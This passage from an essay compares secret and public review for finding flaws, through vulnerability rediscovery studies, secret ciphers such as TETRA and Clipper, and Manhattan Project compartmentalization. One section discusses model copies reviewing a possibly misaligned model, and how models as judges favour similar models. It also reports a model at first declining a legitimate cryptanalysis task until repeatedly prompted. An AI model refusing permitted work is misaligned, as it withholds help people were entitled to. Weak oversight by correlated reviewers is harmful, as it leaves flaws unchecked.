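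*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, used records of a stockpile of zero-days from 2002 to 2016. CyberScoop reported that others had discovered 0.87% of them after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. If others had discovered 5.7% of the remaining flaws each year, the total after 14 years would have been 56%. The flaws that outlast the early years may be harder to find, though few can have been old enough to count towards the 14-year figure.

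Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) reached a higher estimate in *Taking Stock*, which examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android, and OpenSSL. Of these, 12.7% had been reported by at least two parties, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. The paper's first version had put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Herr and colleagues then found that they had counted duplicates generated by Google's testing software and repeat reports from the same person.

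The two studies measured different things:

| | RAND | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws counted | A private stockpile | Flaws reported to software makers |
| What counts as a second find | The flaw becomes public | Another party reports it |
| Rate | 5.7% after a year | 12.7% across all the records |

Stockpiled flaws are probably more obscure than those reported to software makers. Herr and colleagues note that an intelligence agency can exploit vulnerabilities that less capable groups would find too difficult to use, while popular browsers attract many people looking for rewards. RAND's method also doesn't count cases where a second agency finds a flaw and keeps it secret. In the reports to software makers, more than 60% of the repeat finds for Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, but repairing a flaw prevents later finds. Either rate may therefore be too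 low.

On RAND's figures, an agency that keeps 100 flaws secret should expect others to find about six of them within a year. That supports keeping some flaws secret for a short time, and it gives a company some time to repair a flaw before announcing it. Over many years, others are much more likely to find a given flaw. Before he lowered his own estimate, Herr told CyberScoop that agencies should hold fewer vulnerabilities or accept stricter scrutiny of those they hold.

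If two parties rarely find the same flaws, many flaws probably remain that neither has found. Nielsen and Landauer applied the same reasoning to overlapping lists. A low rate of overlap also means an organisation that discovers a flaw in widely used software and keeps it secret cannot count on someone else to report it soon. These rates come from a time when people did most of the searching. Attackers and defenders who run the same AI model over the same code should find the same flaws more often.

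### Copies of a model as reviewers

Language models have made it cheap to attempt the same task many times. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes how cost once confined the technique mostly to safety-critical systems, and how people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that models write programs. A company can also use language models to add reviewers.

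Language models also make the same errors more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

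The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not give the chance that two models both overlook a flaw. Some of the agreement may also come from exam questions that have one especially tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key. Still, the trend weakens the hope that better models will catch one another's errors, and models have improved a great deal since those studies.

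Copies of one model are the extreme case of similar reviewers. They don't miss exactly the same flaws, because a model's output is partly random and each run may follow a different line of reasoning. But running more copies still repeats one method, much like running a fuzzer on more machines. In the example with easy and hard faults, it would take 17 copies to match two reviewers with complementary strengths.

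Shared errors are a bigger problem when a copy of a model reviews code the model wrote or checks the model itself for flaws. Knight and Leveson thought that people who design tests are likely to make the same mistakes as the people who write the programs. A copy starts with the same misconceptions as the original model, and if the original is misaligned, the copy is too.

A company can estimate the size of this blind spot as Schneider and colleagues did, by planting known flaws, running many copies, and counting the flaws that no copy reports. If adding copies stops lowering the count, the money is better spent on a different kind of reviewer, such as a fuzzer, a human specialist or a rival company's model. The test works only for flaws that somebody has thought to plant, so people from outside the team should choose them.

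## Secret ciphers and publicly reviewed ciphers

Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, holds that a cipher should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. A user can replace a stolen key in minutes, much faster than anyone could replace a cipher built into millions of devices.

The principle lets designers keep a cipher secret, as long as its strength doesn't depend on the secrecy. Governments and standards bodies have kept some ciphers secret and published others, which makes cryptography the nearest thing to a natural experiment on secret review. A few people bound by confidentiality agreements reviewed the secret ciphers, while anyone could try to attack the published ones. The comparison isn't clean, because the bodies that chose secrecy sometimes wanted to hide a weakness and sometimes wanted to protect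 their best methods. Also, if nobody has extracted a secret cipher, outsiders may not know whether it is excellent or terrible.

### TETRA's confidential ciphers

TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) is a European standard for the radios that police, armies, ambulance crews, railways and power companies use in more than 100 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted it in 1995. ETSI published most of the standard but kept its four encryption algorithms, TEA1 to TEA4, confidential. Only approved manufacturers and others who signed a strict non-disclosure agreement could read them, and manufacturers had to protect their radios against attempts to extract the algorithms.

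Three researchers at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, with a grant from the non-profit NLnet foundation, recovered three of the four ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio and its software. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) describes five vulnerabilities, two of them critical.

One of the critical vulnerabilities was in TEA1, the cipher for general commercial use. Its makers advertised an 80-bit key, but a secret step in the cipher cut the key to 32 bits. An ordinary laptop can try every 32-bit key in about a minute, but at that speed it would need more than 500 million years to try every 80-bit key.

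The designers of TETRA's cipher shortened its key on purpose. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, said in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that nobody could have exported the cipher from Europe at full strength. A group of cryptographers, some of them government employees, designed it, and ETSI's TETRA project learned of the shortened key only when they delivered the cipher. Manufacturers also knew about the shortened key, but their customers, including operators of pipelines and electricity grids, generally did not.

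TEA1's makers knew about its weakness, so the case is strong evidence that secrecy can keep a known flaw from the people who bear the risk, but only weak evidence about whether secrecy stops makers from finding flaws. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* (Alich, Askeland and colleagues) says the weakness is apparent to anyone who has the cipher's description. A reviewer would almost certainly have found it, but it stayed out of public view for 28 years because those who had the description had agreed not to share it.

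The other critical vulnerability, which is more relevant to detection, allowed an attacker with a false base station to decrypt radio messages and possibly insert fake ones, whichever cipher the network used. Murgatroyd said the researchers had shown ETSI three vulnerabilities that it wasn't "really aware of." He also pointed out that everything they found, apart from the weakness in TEA1, was in the part of the standard that ETSI had published. Anyone could therefore have found those flaws since the 1990s.

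That is a fair point against blaming secrecy for all five flaws, and it resembles Heartbleed, where public code went unread. Meijer and colleagues agree that one of the worst flaws could have been found without the secret ciphers. They speculate that the secrecy discouraged researchers from studying TETRA, since nobody could analyse the security of the whole system without its central parts. If they are right, a company that withholds one component may also lose outside review of the components it publishes.

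ETSI (2023) replied that it did not consider the weakening a "backdoor", that export controls determined the strength of the encryption, and that it knew of no attacks on working networks. Attacks could have gone unnoticed, however, because someone who only listens to radio traffic and decrypts it leaves no trace. Meijer and colleagues thought that hostile states probably had the specifications already.

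But secrecy may well have kept out less capable eavesdroppers. Publication ended that protection while many operators still had the old equipment. The researchers reduced the harm by telling ETSI in early 2022, more than a year before they published, and ETSI released a revised standard in October 2022. Murgatroyd conceded to Zero Day that existing customers still weren't protected.

### What ETSI opened and what turned up next

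The revised standard came with three new ciphers, TEA5 to TEA7, which ETSI also kept secret. Murgatroyd said governments had strongly recommended secrecy. He answered "I don't know" when asked why ETSI didn't publish the ciphers anyway, since it was free to.

ETSI changed course within months, announcing in November 2023 that its TETRA committee had agreed unanimously, at a meeting attended by operators, manufacturers and governments, to publish all seven ciphers and both versions of the authentication system. ETSI gave the standard argument for public review, that scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws "before widespread deployment occurs."

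Outsiders could check a private assurance about TEA3, a cipher used by police and emergency services outside Europe, because the Dutch researchers had already published their reconstruction of it. Meijer and colleagues had noticed an odd component in the cipher. Murgatroyd had asked British government cryptographers about it, and they told him it was harmless. Zero Day's interviewer thought government cryptographers would say that whether or not it was true. Another cryptographer had told her that the component "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and predicted a published attack within about a year.

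Nine academics, Alich and colleagues, then studied TEA3 and found that one part of the cipher repeats after about 2^40 states, when it should repeat only after about 2^80. If one of the cipher's inputs were at least 32 bits long, this would allow an attack on roughly three-quarters of keys that is faster than trying every key, but the input is only 29 bits long. The academics could not turn any of the oddities into a practical attack, so the government cryptographers' answer has held up so far. But until the Dutch researchers published the cipher, a police force in another country had no way to tell such an answer from a self-serving one.

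In August 2025 the three Dutch researchers presented further findings on TETRA's end-to-end encryption, an additional layer that protects a message from one radio to another. ETSI had recommended this layer in 2023 as the fix for TEA1's weakness. According to iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms*, one version cuts a 128-bit key to 56 bits. heise online's *Digital public authority radio* reports that the key was apparently shortened because of export controls, as before, and that nobody had clearly told customers. An industry association had developed the layer separately from ETSI's standard, and the researchers had to reverse-engineer it.

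The team reported six new vulnerabilities. It also judged a fix for the critical false-base-station flaw of 2023 to be insufficient, according to Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities*. One small firm therefore found all 11 of these published vulnerabilities and checked whether a repair worked, which is little public review for a system that most of the world's police forces rely on.

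### Five cleared experts and one man with a sample card

An organization can get outside review without publication by giving a few experts security clearances and access to the secret material. The American government tried this in 1993 with the Clipper chip. Clipper encrypted telephone calls with a secret cipher called Skipjack, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. The chip also sent a data field with each call that would let police with legal authority recover the key. The government kept the master keys needed to use that field.

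Many cryptographers suspected that the cipher Skipjack had a hidden weakness. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the American government, invited 11 outside experts to examine it. The experts would need security clearances, and could publish their conclusions but not how the cipher worked. Six declined, according to *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993).

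The other five issued their findings in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) on 28 July 1993, just over five weeks after their first meeting. They found no significant risk that anyone would break the cipher by a shortcut, or by trying every key within the next 30 to 40 years. They also concluded that its strength did not depend on its secrecy, so it satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle even though the government kept it secret for other reasons.

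The reviewers acknowledged that they had not done a full evaluation, which would have taken "many man-years of effort". They mostly reviewed the NSA's own design and testing process, and they ran their own tests on an NSA computer with help from NSA staff, so they were far from independent of the agency. But the process they described was impressive. Dozens of NSA evaluators had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year. To avoid a shared blind spot without bringing in outsiders, the agency had included less experienced people "untainted by past approaches."

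The five reviewers' verdict on the cipher has held up. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, and nobody has since published a practical attack on the complete cipher. The problem was outside the cipher. NSA staff had briefed the reviewers on the police-access field, but the reviewers left the rest of the system for a later report because parts of it were still being designed. Before they reported, Jim Bidzos, who ran a company selling a rival encryption system, had complained that they would see only part of Clipper.

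Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found the flaw in the access field. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recounts that the NSA invited him to its headquarters and gave him sample cards containing a related chip. He asked whether he could publish what he found, and to his surprise the agency agreed. He had the equivalent of black-box access and did not know the cipher or the exact layout of the field.

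Most critics at the time were asking whether Skipjack was sound, which nobody could settle without classified information. Blaze instead used the hardware to investigate what stopped a user from keeping the strong encryption while disabling the police access, and he found that the check meant to prevent this was too weak. He circulated his paper in April 1994, a year after the government announced Clipper, and *The New York Times* soon put the story on its front page.

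NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* said that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could defeat the feature. It added that the method was too slow for telephone calls, as Blaze had also said, and that it did not endanger the privacy of anyone's messages. If the researchers did know, the secret team had accepted the flaw as a trade-off rather than missed it. The public would then have been in much the same position as TETRA's customers, debating a system whose makers had not disclosed its known limits. Clipper failed over the next few years, and Blaze thinks high costs and distrust would have killed it even without him.

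### When the secret experts were ahead

The history of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) supports the opposite case. IBM designed the cipher around 1974, and the American government made it a national standard in 1977. The government published the algorithm, but neither it nor IBM published the reasons for its design. Many outsiders suspected that they were hiding a trapdoor.

Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that he and the other IBM designers had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed the cipher's central components to resist it. This attack encrypts pairs of messages with a known difference between them and looks for patterns in how the results differ, which can reveal information about the key. After talks with the NSA, the designers kept the method secret because it worked against many ciphers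 and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if they had published it.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, began working on differential cryptanalysis in 1988. The first publications on it began to appear in 1990, about 15 years after IBM's team knew of it. Their attack on DES requires the target to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considered infeasible. Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own design, but the strength of DES against the attack is publicly documented, and Biham and Shamir recorded his disclosure in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*.

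The secrecy protected users of DES but left some other ciphers vulnerable. The Japanese company NTT published its FEAL cipher without knowing what IBM knew, and FEAL was among the early ciphers broken after outsiders rediscovered differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith's account implies that the NSA regarded such weaknesses in other people's ciphers as an advantage. An organisation can be far ahead of the public in finding flaws and still do nothing to fix them in systems it doesn't want to protect.

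The NSA was also ahead with hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and it is secure only if nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint. In 1993 NIST issued an NSA design, later known as SHA-0. In April 1994 NIST announced a correction for a "minor flaw" that government mathematicians had discovered. *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (NIST, 1994) acknowledged that the flaw had made the standard less secure than people had thought. The corrected version, SHA-1, differed by one small operation, and NIST gave no technical explanation for the change.

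Outsiders had by then published attacks on two related hash functions, but these did not work on SHA-0. Chabaud and Joux's *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* did not appear until 1998. It described a method for finding two inputs with the same fingerprint in about 2^61 operations, when a secure function of that size should require 2^80. That is roughly 500,000 times less work, though still beyond the computers of the day. The method had no such advantage against SHA-1, which was strong evidence that the unexplained correction had helped. When researchers announced an actual break in August 2004, NIST (2004) described SHA-0 as "long superseded."

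The government found the flaw in SHA-0 in about a year, while the public needed about five. But the NSA's review before publication had missed it, despite the agency's knowledge and staff. The NSA is also unusual among secret organizations. If it put anything like as much effort into SHA-0 as into Skipjack, it paid dozens of specialists to attack the design, many of them full time. And it wanted these standards to be strong. TEA1's designers were presumably competent too, but governments had given them a different goal.

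### SIKE and HAWK

NIST now chooses most of its cryptographic standards through open competitions. Designers submit algorithms in public, anyone may try to break them, and after several rounds NIST adopts those that withstand the attacks. The recent competitions are for methods that should resist quantum computers, which could break much of the cryptography in use today.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, entered one of these competitions in 2017 and was still under consideration in July 2022. That month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Belgian university KU Leuven broke it. Their attack took about an hour on an ordinary computer and relied on a theorem that a pure mathematician had published in 1997. Many cryptographers had studied SIKE during its five years of public review, but they either didn't know the theorem or hadn't seen its relevance.

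A later competition included HAWK, a digital signature scheme, used to prove who sent a message or published a file. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview then found and verified an attack on it in 60 hours, for about $100,000 in computing charges. The one researcher supervising the model was a theoretical computer scientist who had no special knowledge of HAWK's branch of cryptography and mostly gave it advice on managing the project.

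The attack depends on a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Earlier work had proved that finding such a symmetry would allow an attack, so reviewers knew where to look, but nobody had established whether one could feasibly be found. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as the designers had intended, which removed much of HAWK's appeal.

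Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it on 28 July. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Several copies of the model had worked on the problem together. One rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, but another took it up and made it work, even though copies share their training and probably many blind spots. The model also showed a deference that human experts will recognise. When Anthropic asked it to improve on attacks against AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, it at first declined because so many people had already studied AES. It needed repeated prompting before it found a faster attack on a version with seven rounds of encryption instead of the full ten. The attack is still wholly impractical and doesn't threaten the full cipher.

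The model found that result in about a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to check it. Anthropic expects cryptographers to face a backlog like the one AI-found software vulnerabilities have already created for programmers.

HAWK's case is an unusual mix of openness and secrecy. The scheme was public, so Anthropic could attack it without permission. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) noted that Mythos, the tool Anthropic used, was still unreleased, so most cryptographers could not have repeated the search with it. Anthropic had a lead over other reviewers, as IBM and the NSA once did. It chose to disclose its findings, and the designers could act on them before anyone depended on HAWK.

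### A published warning and a slow response

Researchers found a flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG early, but this did not help much. The algorithm produces random numbers that other software uses to make keys, so anyone who can predict its output can work out the keys. The NSA designed it, and NIST included it in a standard in 2006. In August 2007, Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed at a cryptography conference that whoever chose the constants in the standard could have kept a secret number that would make the output predictable. They did not accuse anyone of having done so, and no one could tell from the published standard whether anyone had.

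NIST did not advise against using Dual_EC_DRBG until September 2013, after newspapers had reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and it announced the algorithm's removal the following April. Meanwhile, the security company RSA shipped a toolkit that used it by default. In 2012, intruders changed one of the constants in the version that Juniper Networks built into its firewalls, which would have let them decrypt customers' private traffic. Juniper disclosed the tampering in December 2015, more than eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning.

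Openness led to the flaw's detection, as intended, after about a year. But the reviewers could show only that a backdoor was *possible*. Any proof that one existed was held by the people who had chosen the constants, and NIST was in no position to overrule the NSA on cryptography with only evidence that a backdoor was possible. Faster generators were available, so cautious engineers could avoid this one, and many did. That may have made the flaw seem less urgent than it was for customers of the companies that kept using the generator.

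### How long the flaws lasted and what they cost

| System | What outsiders could examine | Time until a flaw became public | Use by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA1 | The surrounding standard, but not the cipher | 28 years | Worldwide |
| Clipper's access field | Sample chips | 1 year | Very limited |
| SHA-0 | The algorithm | 1 year, through the NSA's correction | Newly adopted |
| SIKE | Everything | 5 years | Not yet a standard |
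| HAWK | Everything | More than 2 years | None |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | The algorithm, but not the origin of its constants | 1 year | Growing, and it continued for years |

Public review can be slow. SIKE's fatal flaw went unnoticed for five years even though the people best qualified to find it could examine the algorithm, and NSA mathematicians corrected SHA-0 in less time. The systems differed more in how much depended on them when their flaws became public. A competition keeps an algorithm out of general use while people attack it, so the failures of SIKE and HAWK undid years of their designers' work but barely affected the public. TETRA's customers had already bought the radios by the time outsiders could examine the ciphers, so replacing the ciphers meant updating or replacing equipment in police cars and power stations around the world.

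A competition makes it hard to put a cipher into use before its review is finished, because rivals and the public can see whether NIST has finished. A secret body could also wait until it had finished its review, though, and an open project can release a flawed product immediately, as OpenSSL did.

The search was often short once a suitable reviewer began. Mythos needed 60 hours for HAWK, and TEA1's weakness was obvious on inspection. Most of the 28 years in TEA1's case, and much of the time in the other cases, passed before anyone with the right knowledge, access and freedom to publish started looking.

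## The American bomb programme, from Oak Ridge to cleared outside review

Between 1942 and 1945 the United States built the first atomic bombs in a secret programme, the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium by increasing its share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. The public could not examine any of this work. Inside the project, Groves restricted information tightly at Oak Ridge but let the scientists at Los Alamos talk freely with one another. The two sites show how much internal rules matter, even within the same secret programme.

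### Who knew what at Oak Ridge

Compartmentalization means giving each person in a secret programme only the information needed for their own task. More than 22,000 people worked at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant, which separated uranium-235 with magnets. According to the plant's historian, Ray Smith, only about 100 of them, the chemists, knew that the material was uranium, and even they could not say the word. Bill Wilcox, one of the chemists, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2006) that he had to call it "Tuballoy" or risk prison. Gladys Owens, who had operated the separation equipment, told Smith in 2004 that she never knew what she was doing.

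Some workers also had to report on one another. Smith describes a reunion at which a man said he had been required to send in a card every week, either blank or with a record of what he had heard anyone say about the project. About half the people in the room had done the same.

Groves feared that an enemy spy network could reconstruct the project from stray phrases, names and places, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). He also wanted people to keep to their own jobs, a rule expressed in the slogan "Stick to your knitting!" Nobody could travel between sites without his permission, and only he knew the whole project.

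Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, argues that Groves understood that the scientists' work was only one of many components the project needed, a point many histories neglect. That helps explain why he wanted control over all of them. But that control also meant that almost nobody could notice a danger that arose between two components.

### What Segrè and Feynman found

Handling enriched uranium posed such a danger. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If enough uranium lies close together, so few neutrons escape that the reaction sustains itself. Physicists call that amount the critical mass. It is much smaller in water than in dry metal, because water slows the neutrons down and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily.

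In his 1975 talk *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled how Los Alamos learned that Oak Ridge's staff did not know this. Los Alamos had been sending Oak Ridge instructions for measuring the uranium-235 in its samples, but the staff kept getting the measurements wrong. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, asked to go and see what they were doing. The Army refused at first, because its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place, but Segrè insisted.

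While walking through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, a solution of uranium nitrate. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they said yes. He asked, "Won't it explode?", but they had never heard that it might.

Army officials knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, which Feynman put at 20 kilograms "or whatever it was". They concluded that there was no danger because the plant would never contain that much purified material, but they did not know about the effect of water. The number they had from another part of the project was correct, but it made them falsely confident because they lacked the physics needed to judge when it applied.

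J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Segrè to go through the entire plant and note where uranium would accumulate. Meanwhile, one group at Los Alamos calculated safe amounts for solutions, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but not those stacked on the other side of the wall, which neutrons could pass through.

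The simple remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to space the boxes farther apart. A colonel wanted Feynman to give staff these rules without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules reliably without understanding them. On Oppenheimer's instructions, he added that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

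Feynman's lecture led the plant engineers to form small groups, make their own calculations and begin redesigning their plants. A few months later they asked him to check the blueprints for a new plant, in which no single stuck valve was supposed to cause a dangerous accumulation. He could not read the drawings and did not know whether a symbol meant a valve or a window, so he pointed at one and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes, told him he was right and took the blueprints away. He had exposed a flaw by accident, because his question made the designers check their work again.

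### How far the technical histories support the story

Feynman was a celebrated storyteller and told this story about 30 years later, so he probably embellished the dialogue. Hugh Paxton, a criticality specialist at Los Alamos, gives a less dramatic account of the period in *Historical Perspective of Criticality Safety in the United States* (1980). He agrees that the builders of Oak Ridge's gaseous diffusion plant and Hanford's chemical processing plant had to proceed without reliable information about critical masses, but says this was "not crucial". Hanford's designers had left generous margins, and the uranium in the diffusion plant was normally a gas, too thin to sustain a chain reaction. The remaining danger was that it might condense, or leave solid deposits if moist air leaked in.

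Paxton does not mention Segrè's or Feynman's visits. His reassurance about thin gas does not apply to the solutions and boxes of powder they saw, so the accounts are compatible. But he shows that secrecy was not the only reason for ignorance at the plants. He explains in another history, reprinted in Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (1992), that experiments to measure critical masses had to wait until there was enough enriched uranium and plutonium, so nobody could have given Oak Ridge a reliable table of safe quantities when construction began.

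Scientists at Los Alamos knew the general principle, however. The physicist Robert Serber explained in lectures there in April 1943 that slow neutrons are more effective. In May 1944 the laboratory started up the Water Boiler, a small reactor fuelled by enriched uranium in water, whose critical mass its theorists had predicted almost exactly. Robert Christy, who did most of those calculations, also led the group that worked out safe limits for Oak Ridge's solutions. So the project already employed someone who could answer the question, but the people handling the uranium did not know they needed to ask it.

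Feynman's claim that the plant "would have blown up" is misleading. A critical mass in a tank gives off radiation that can kill anyone close to it, but it does not explode like a bomb. Paxton records an accident of this kind at Y-12 in June 1958, when uranium solution washed into a drum. Eight people were exposed to radiation, five of them at doses high enough to make them seriously ill. The reaction released about as much heat as nine kilograms of TNT, but only around 5% of it came in the first burst. Feynman also said that water reduces the critical mass to less than a tenth, then corrected himself to a hundredth. The true figure is roughly a twentieth, since about 0.8 kilograms of uranium-235 is enough in water, compared with the 15 kilograms Los Alamos first estimated for a bomb using a metal sphere surrounded by a neutron reflector.

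Oak Ridge already had its own criticality specialists when the 1958 accident happened. It was the first in a run of similar accidents that lasted until 1964, all in plants that recovered uranium or plutonium from scrap. Paxton suspected that a lucky decade had made people less careful, and some of the equipment was out of date.

Experts had accidents too. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* lists two at Los Alamos, in August 1945 and May 1946, that happened while someone was stacking neutron-reflecting material around a plutonium core by hand. They killed Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, who both understood the danger well. The laboratory began controlling such experiments remotely only after the second accident. Knowing about a danger made it possible to design safer equipment, but did not guarantee that anyone would.

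Feynman's lecture at Oak Ridge gave away few secrets. Physicists had published a great deal about fission and neutrons before the war, and nothing he taught explained how to build a bomb. But more people did learn what their plant was for, which Groves had tried hard to prevent.

### Open discussion inside the fence at Los Alamos

Many of the scientists recruited for Los Alamos had worked under compartmentalization on other wartime projects and vigorously opposed it. *Manhattan District History*, the laboratory's official history (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), describes a compromise in which scientists could exchange information freely inside the laboratory and in return accepted stricter isolation from the outside world than the Army might otherwise have demanded. This was one reason for choosing such a remote site. Groves made Oppenheimer responsible for security policy, which guaranteed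 that the military would not control what scientists told one another.

Oppenheimer held weekly meetings where senior staff discussed the project's main problems. Groves also let in a few outsiders. In April 1943 he sent a five-member reviewing committee to the laboratory's planning conferences. Its members included the research director of a machine-tool company, two Harvard scientists, and a chairman from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

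Scientists who were free to speak did not always do so. Feynman recalled that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, whom most of the scientists revered, asked to talk to him before a meeting with the senior staff. Bohr had noticed that Feynman, then a junior physicist, was the only one willing to tell him when an idea was crazy. If everyone else at a meeting defers to one person, a large audience adds few independent reviewers.

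The openness didn't reach everybody, either. The Army had assigned young technicians to run the laboratory's IBM calculating machines without telling them what the numbers meant. They completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the work, they completed nine in three months. Feynman credits most of the improvement to the explanation, although a new supervisor and a way of running several problems at once must also have helped.

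The technicians also became better at correcting errors. They noticed that a mistake on one punched card affected only neighbouring cards at first, then spread a little farther with each cycle. Instead of restarting the whole calculation, they reran a small set of cards around the mistake until it caught up with the main set, then replaced the bad results.

### The flaw in the plutonium gun

The most important flaw that Los Alamos caught was in one of its own designs, a planned plutonium bomb that would work like a gun, firing one piece of plutonium into another to create more than a critical mass. If a stray neutron started the chain reaction before the pieces had fully come together, the bomb would blow itself apart with little power. The gun therefore had to be very fast, and the plutonium had to emit few neutrons of its own.

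*Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the official history, calls what followed the best illustration of how the laboratory's different lines of research helped one another. It happened in several steps:

- In the summer of 1943 the laboratory heard a report from France that polonium emitted neutrons which impurities could not explain. The scientists doubted it, but the governing board recorded it and decided to look into every source of spontaneous neutrons. Staff began building much more sensitive neutron counters.
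- Another group was measuring spontaneous fission, in which nuclei split and release neutrons without being hit by one. Early samples of plutonium, made in a cyclotron, released few enough neutrons for the gun to work.
- A third line of work supported a bomb made of uranium hydride, an idea that the laboratory later gave up. It showed that uranium-235 sometimes absorbs a neutron without splitting. If plutonium-239 did the same, it would turn into a new isotope, plutonium-240. Plutonium left longer in a reactor would contain more of it.
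- In the summer of 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from the reactor at Oak Ridge, which had absorbed far more neutrons than the cyclotron samples. Tests confirmed that it contained plutonium-240 and that this isotope underwent spontaneous fission at a high rate.

Plutonium from Hanford's reactors running at full power would release so many neutrons that no practical gun could be fast enough. Removing the plutonium-240 would have required another enormous separation plant, and there was no time to build one. In August 1944, a month before Hanford's first reactor began operating, the laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun. It reorganised around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Few people there were confident that implosion would work, but it worked less than a year later, first in the New Mexico desert and then over Nagasaki.

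Open discussion was only part of the reason the problem was caught. Anyone who tested the reactor-made plutonium for spontaneous fission would have found it, and a compartmentalized laboratory might well have assigned someone to do so. The exchange between groups gave the scientists a reason to suspect trouble, the instruments to check for it, and an explanation that let them predict how much worse the plutonium from Hanford would be. It also allowed the laboratory to change course within weeks. In a compartmentalized project, the gun's designers might have kept refining it while others debated whether to tell them.

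The reassuring early result was correct for the cyclotron plutonium that the scientists had tested. However carefully they examined that material, only a sample from the production process revealed the flaw.

### Fuchs and Hall

At least two physicists at Los Alamos described the implosion bomb to Soviet intelligence: Klaus Fuchs, a German-born member of the British team, and Theodore Hall, an American who arrived at 18. The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the design of the one used at Nagasaki.

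Colleagues of Fuchs and Hall were quick to notice errors in physics but did not realise that either man was a spy. Feynman was a friend of Fuchs and borrowed his car to go to Albuquerque when his own wife was dying. He later learned that Fuchs had used the same car to carry secrets to Santa Fe. Fuchs confessed in 1950, and the American government never prosecuted Hall.

Internal openness was only partly to blame for the leak. Fuchs and Hall both worked on implosion, so even under Groves's usual rules each would have known something valuable. Fuchs had begun spying in Britain in 1941, before Los Alamos existed, and Hawkins and colleagues name him among the British theorists whose results the Americans already had in 1942. But free discussion let both men learn how their own work fitted into the whole design, as Groves had feared. The compromise had relied on fences, guards and censored mail,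 which could not stop a trusted employee from driving to town with secrets.

For the United States, open discussion was worth the espionage if it saved the plutonium bomb and the spies only hastened a Soviet bomb that was coming anyway. Nobody can test how far the American project would have got without open discussion, or the Soviet one without spies. The Oak Ridge lecture is much easier to judge, because it prevented a likely accident by telling a limited group of people facts that were of little use to a spy.

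### Rival laboratories and what they could not see

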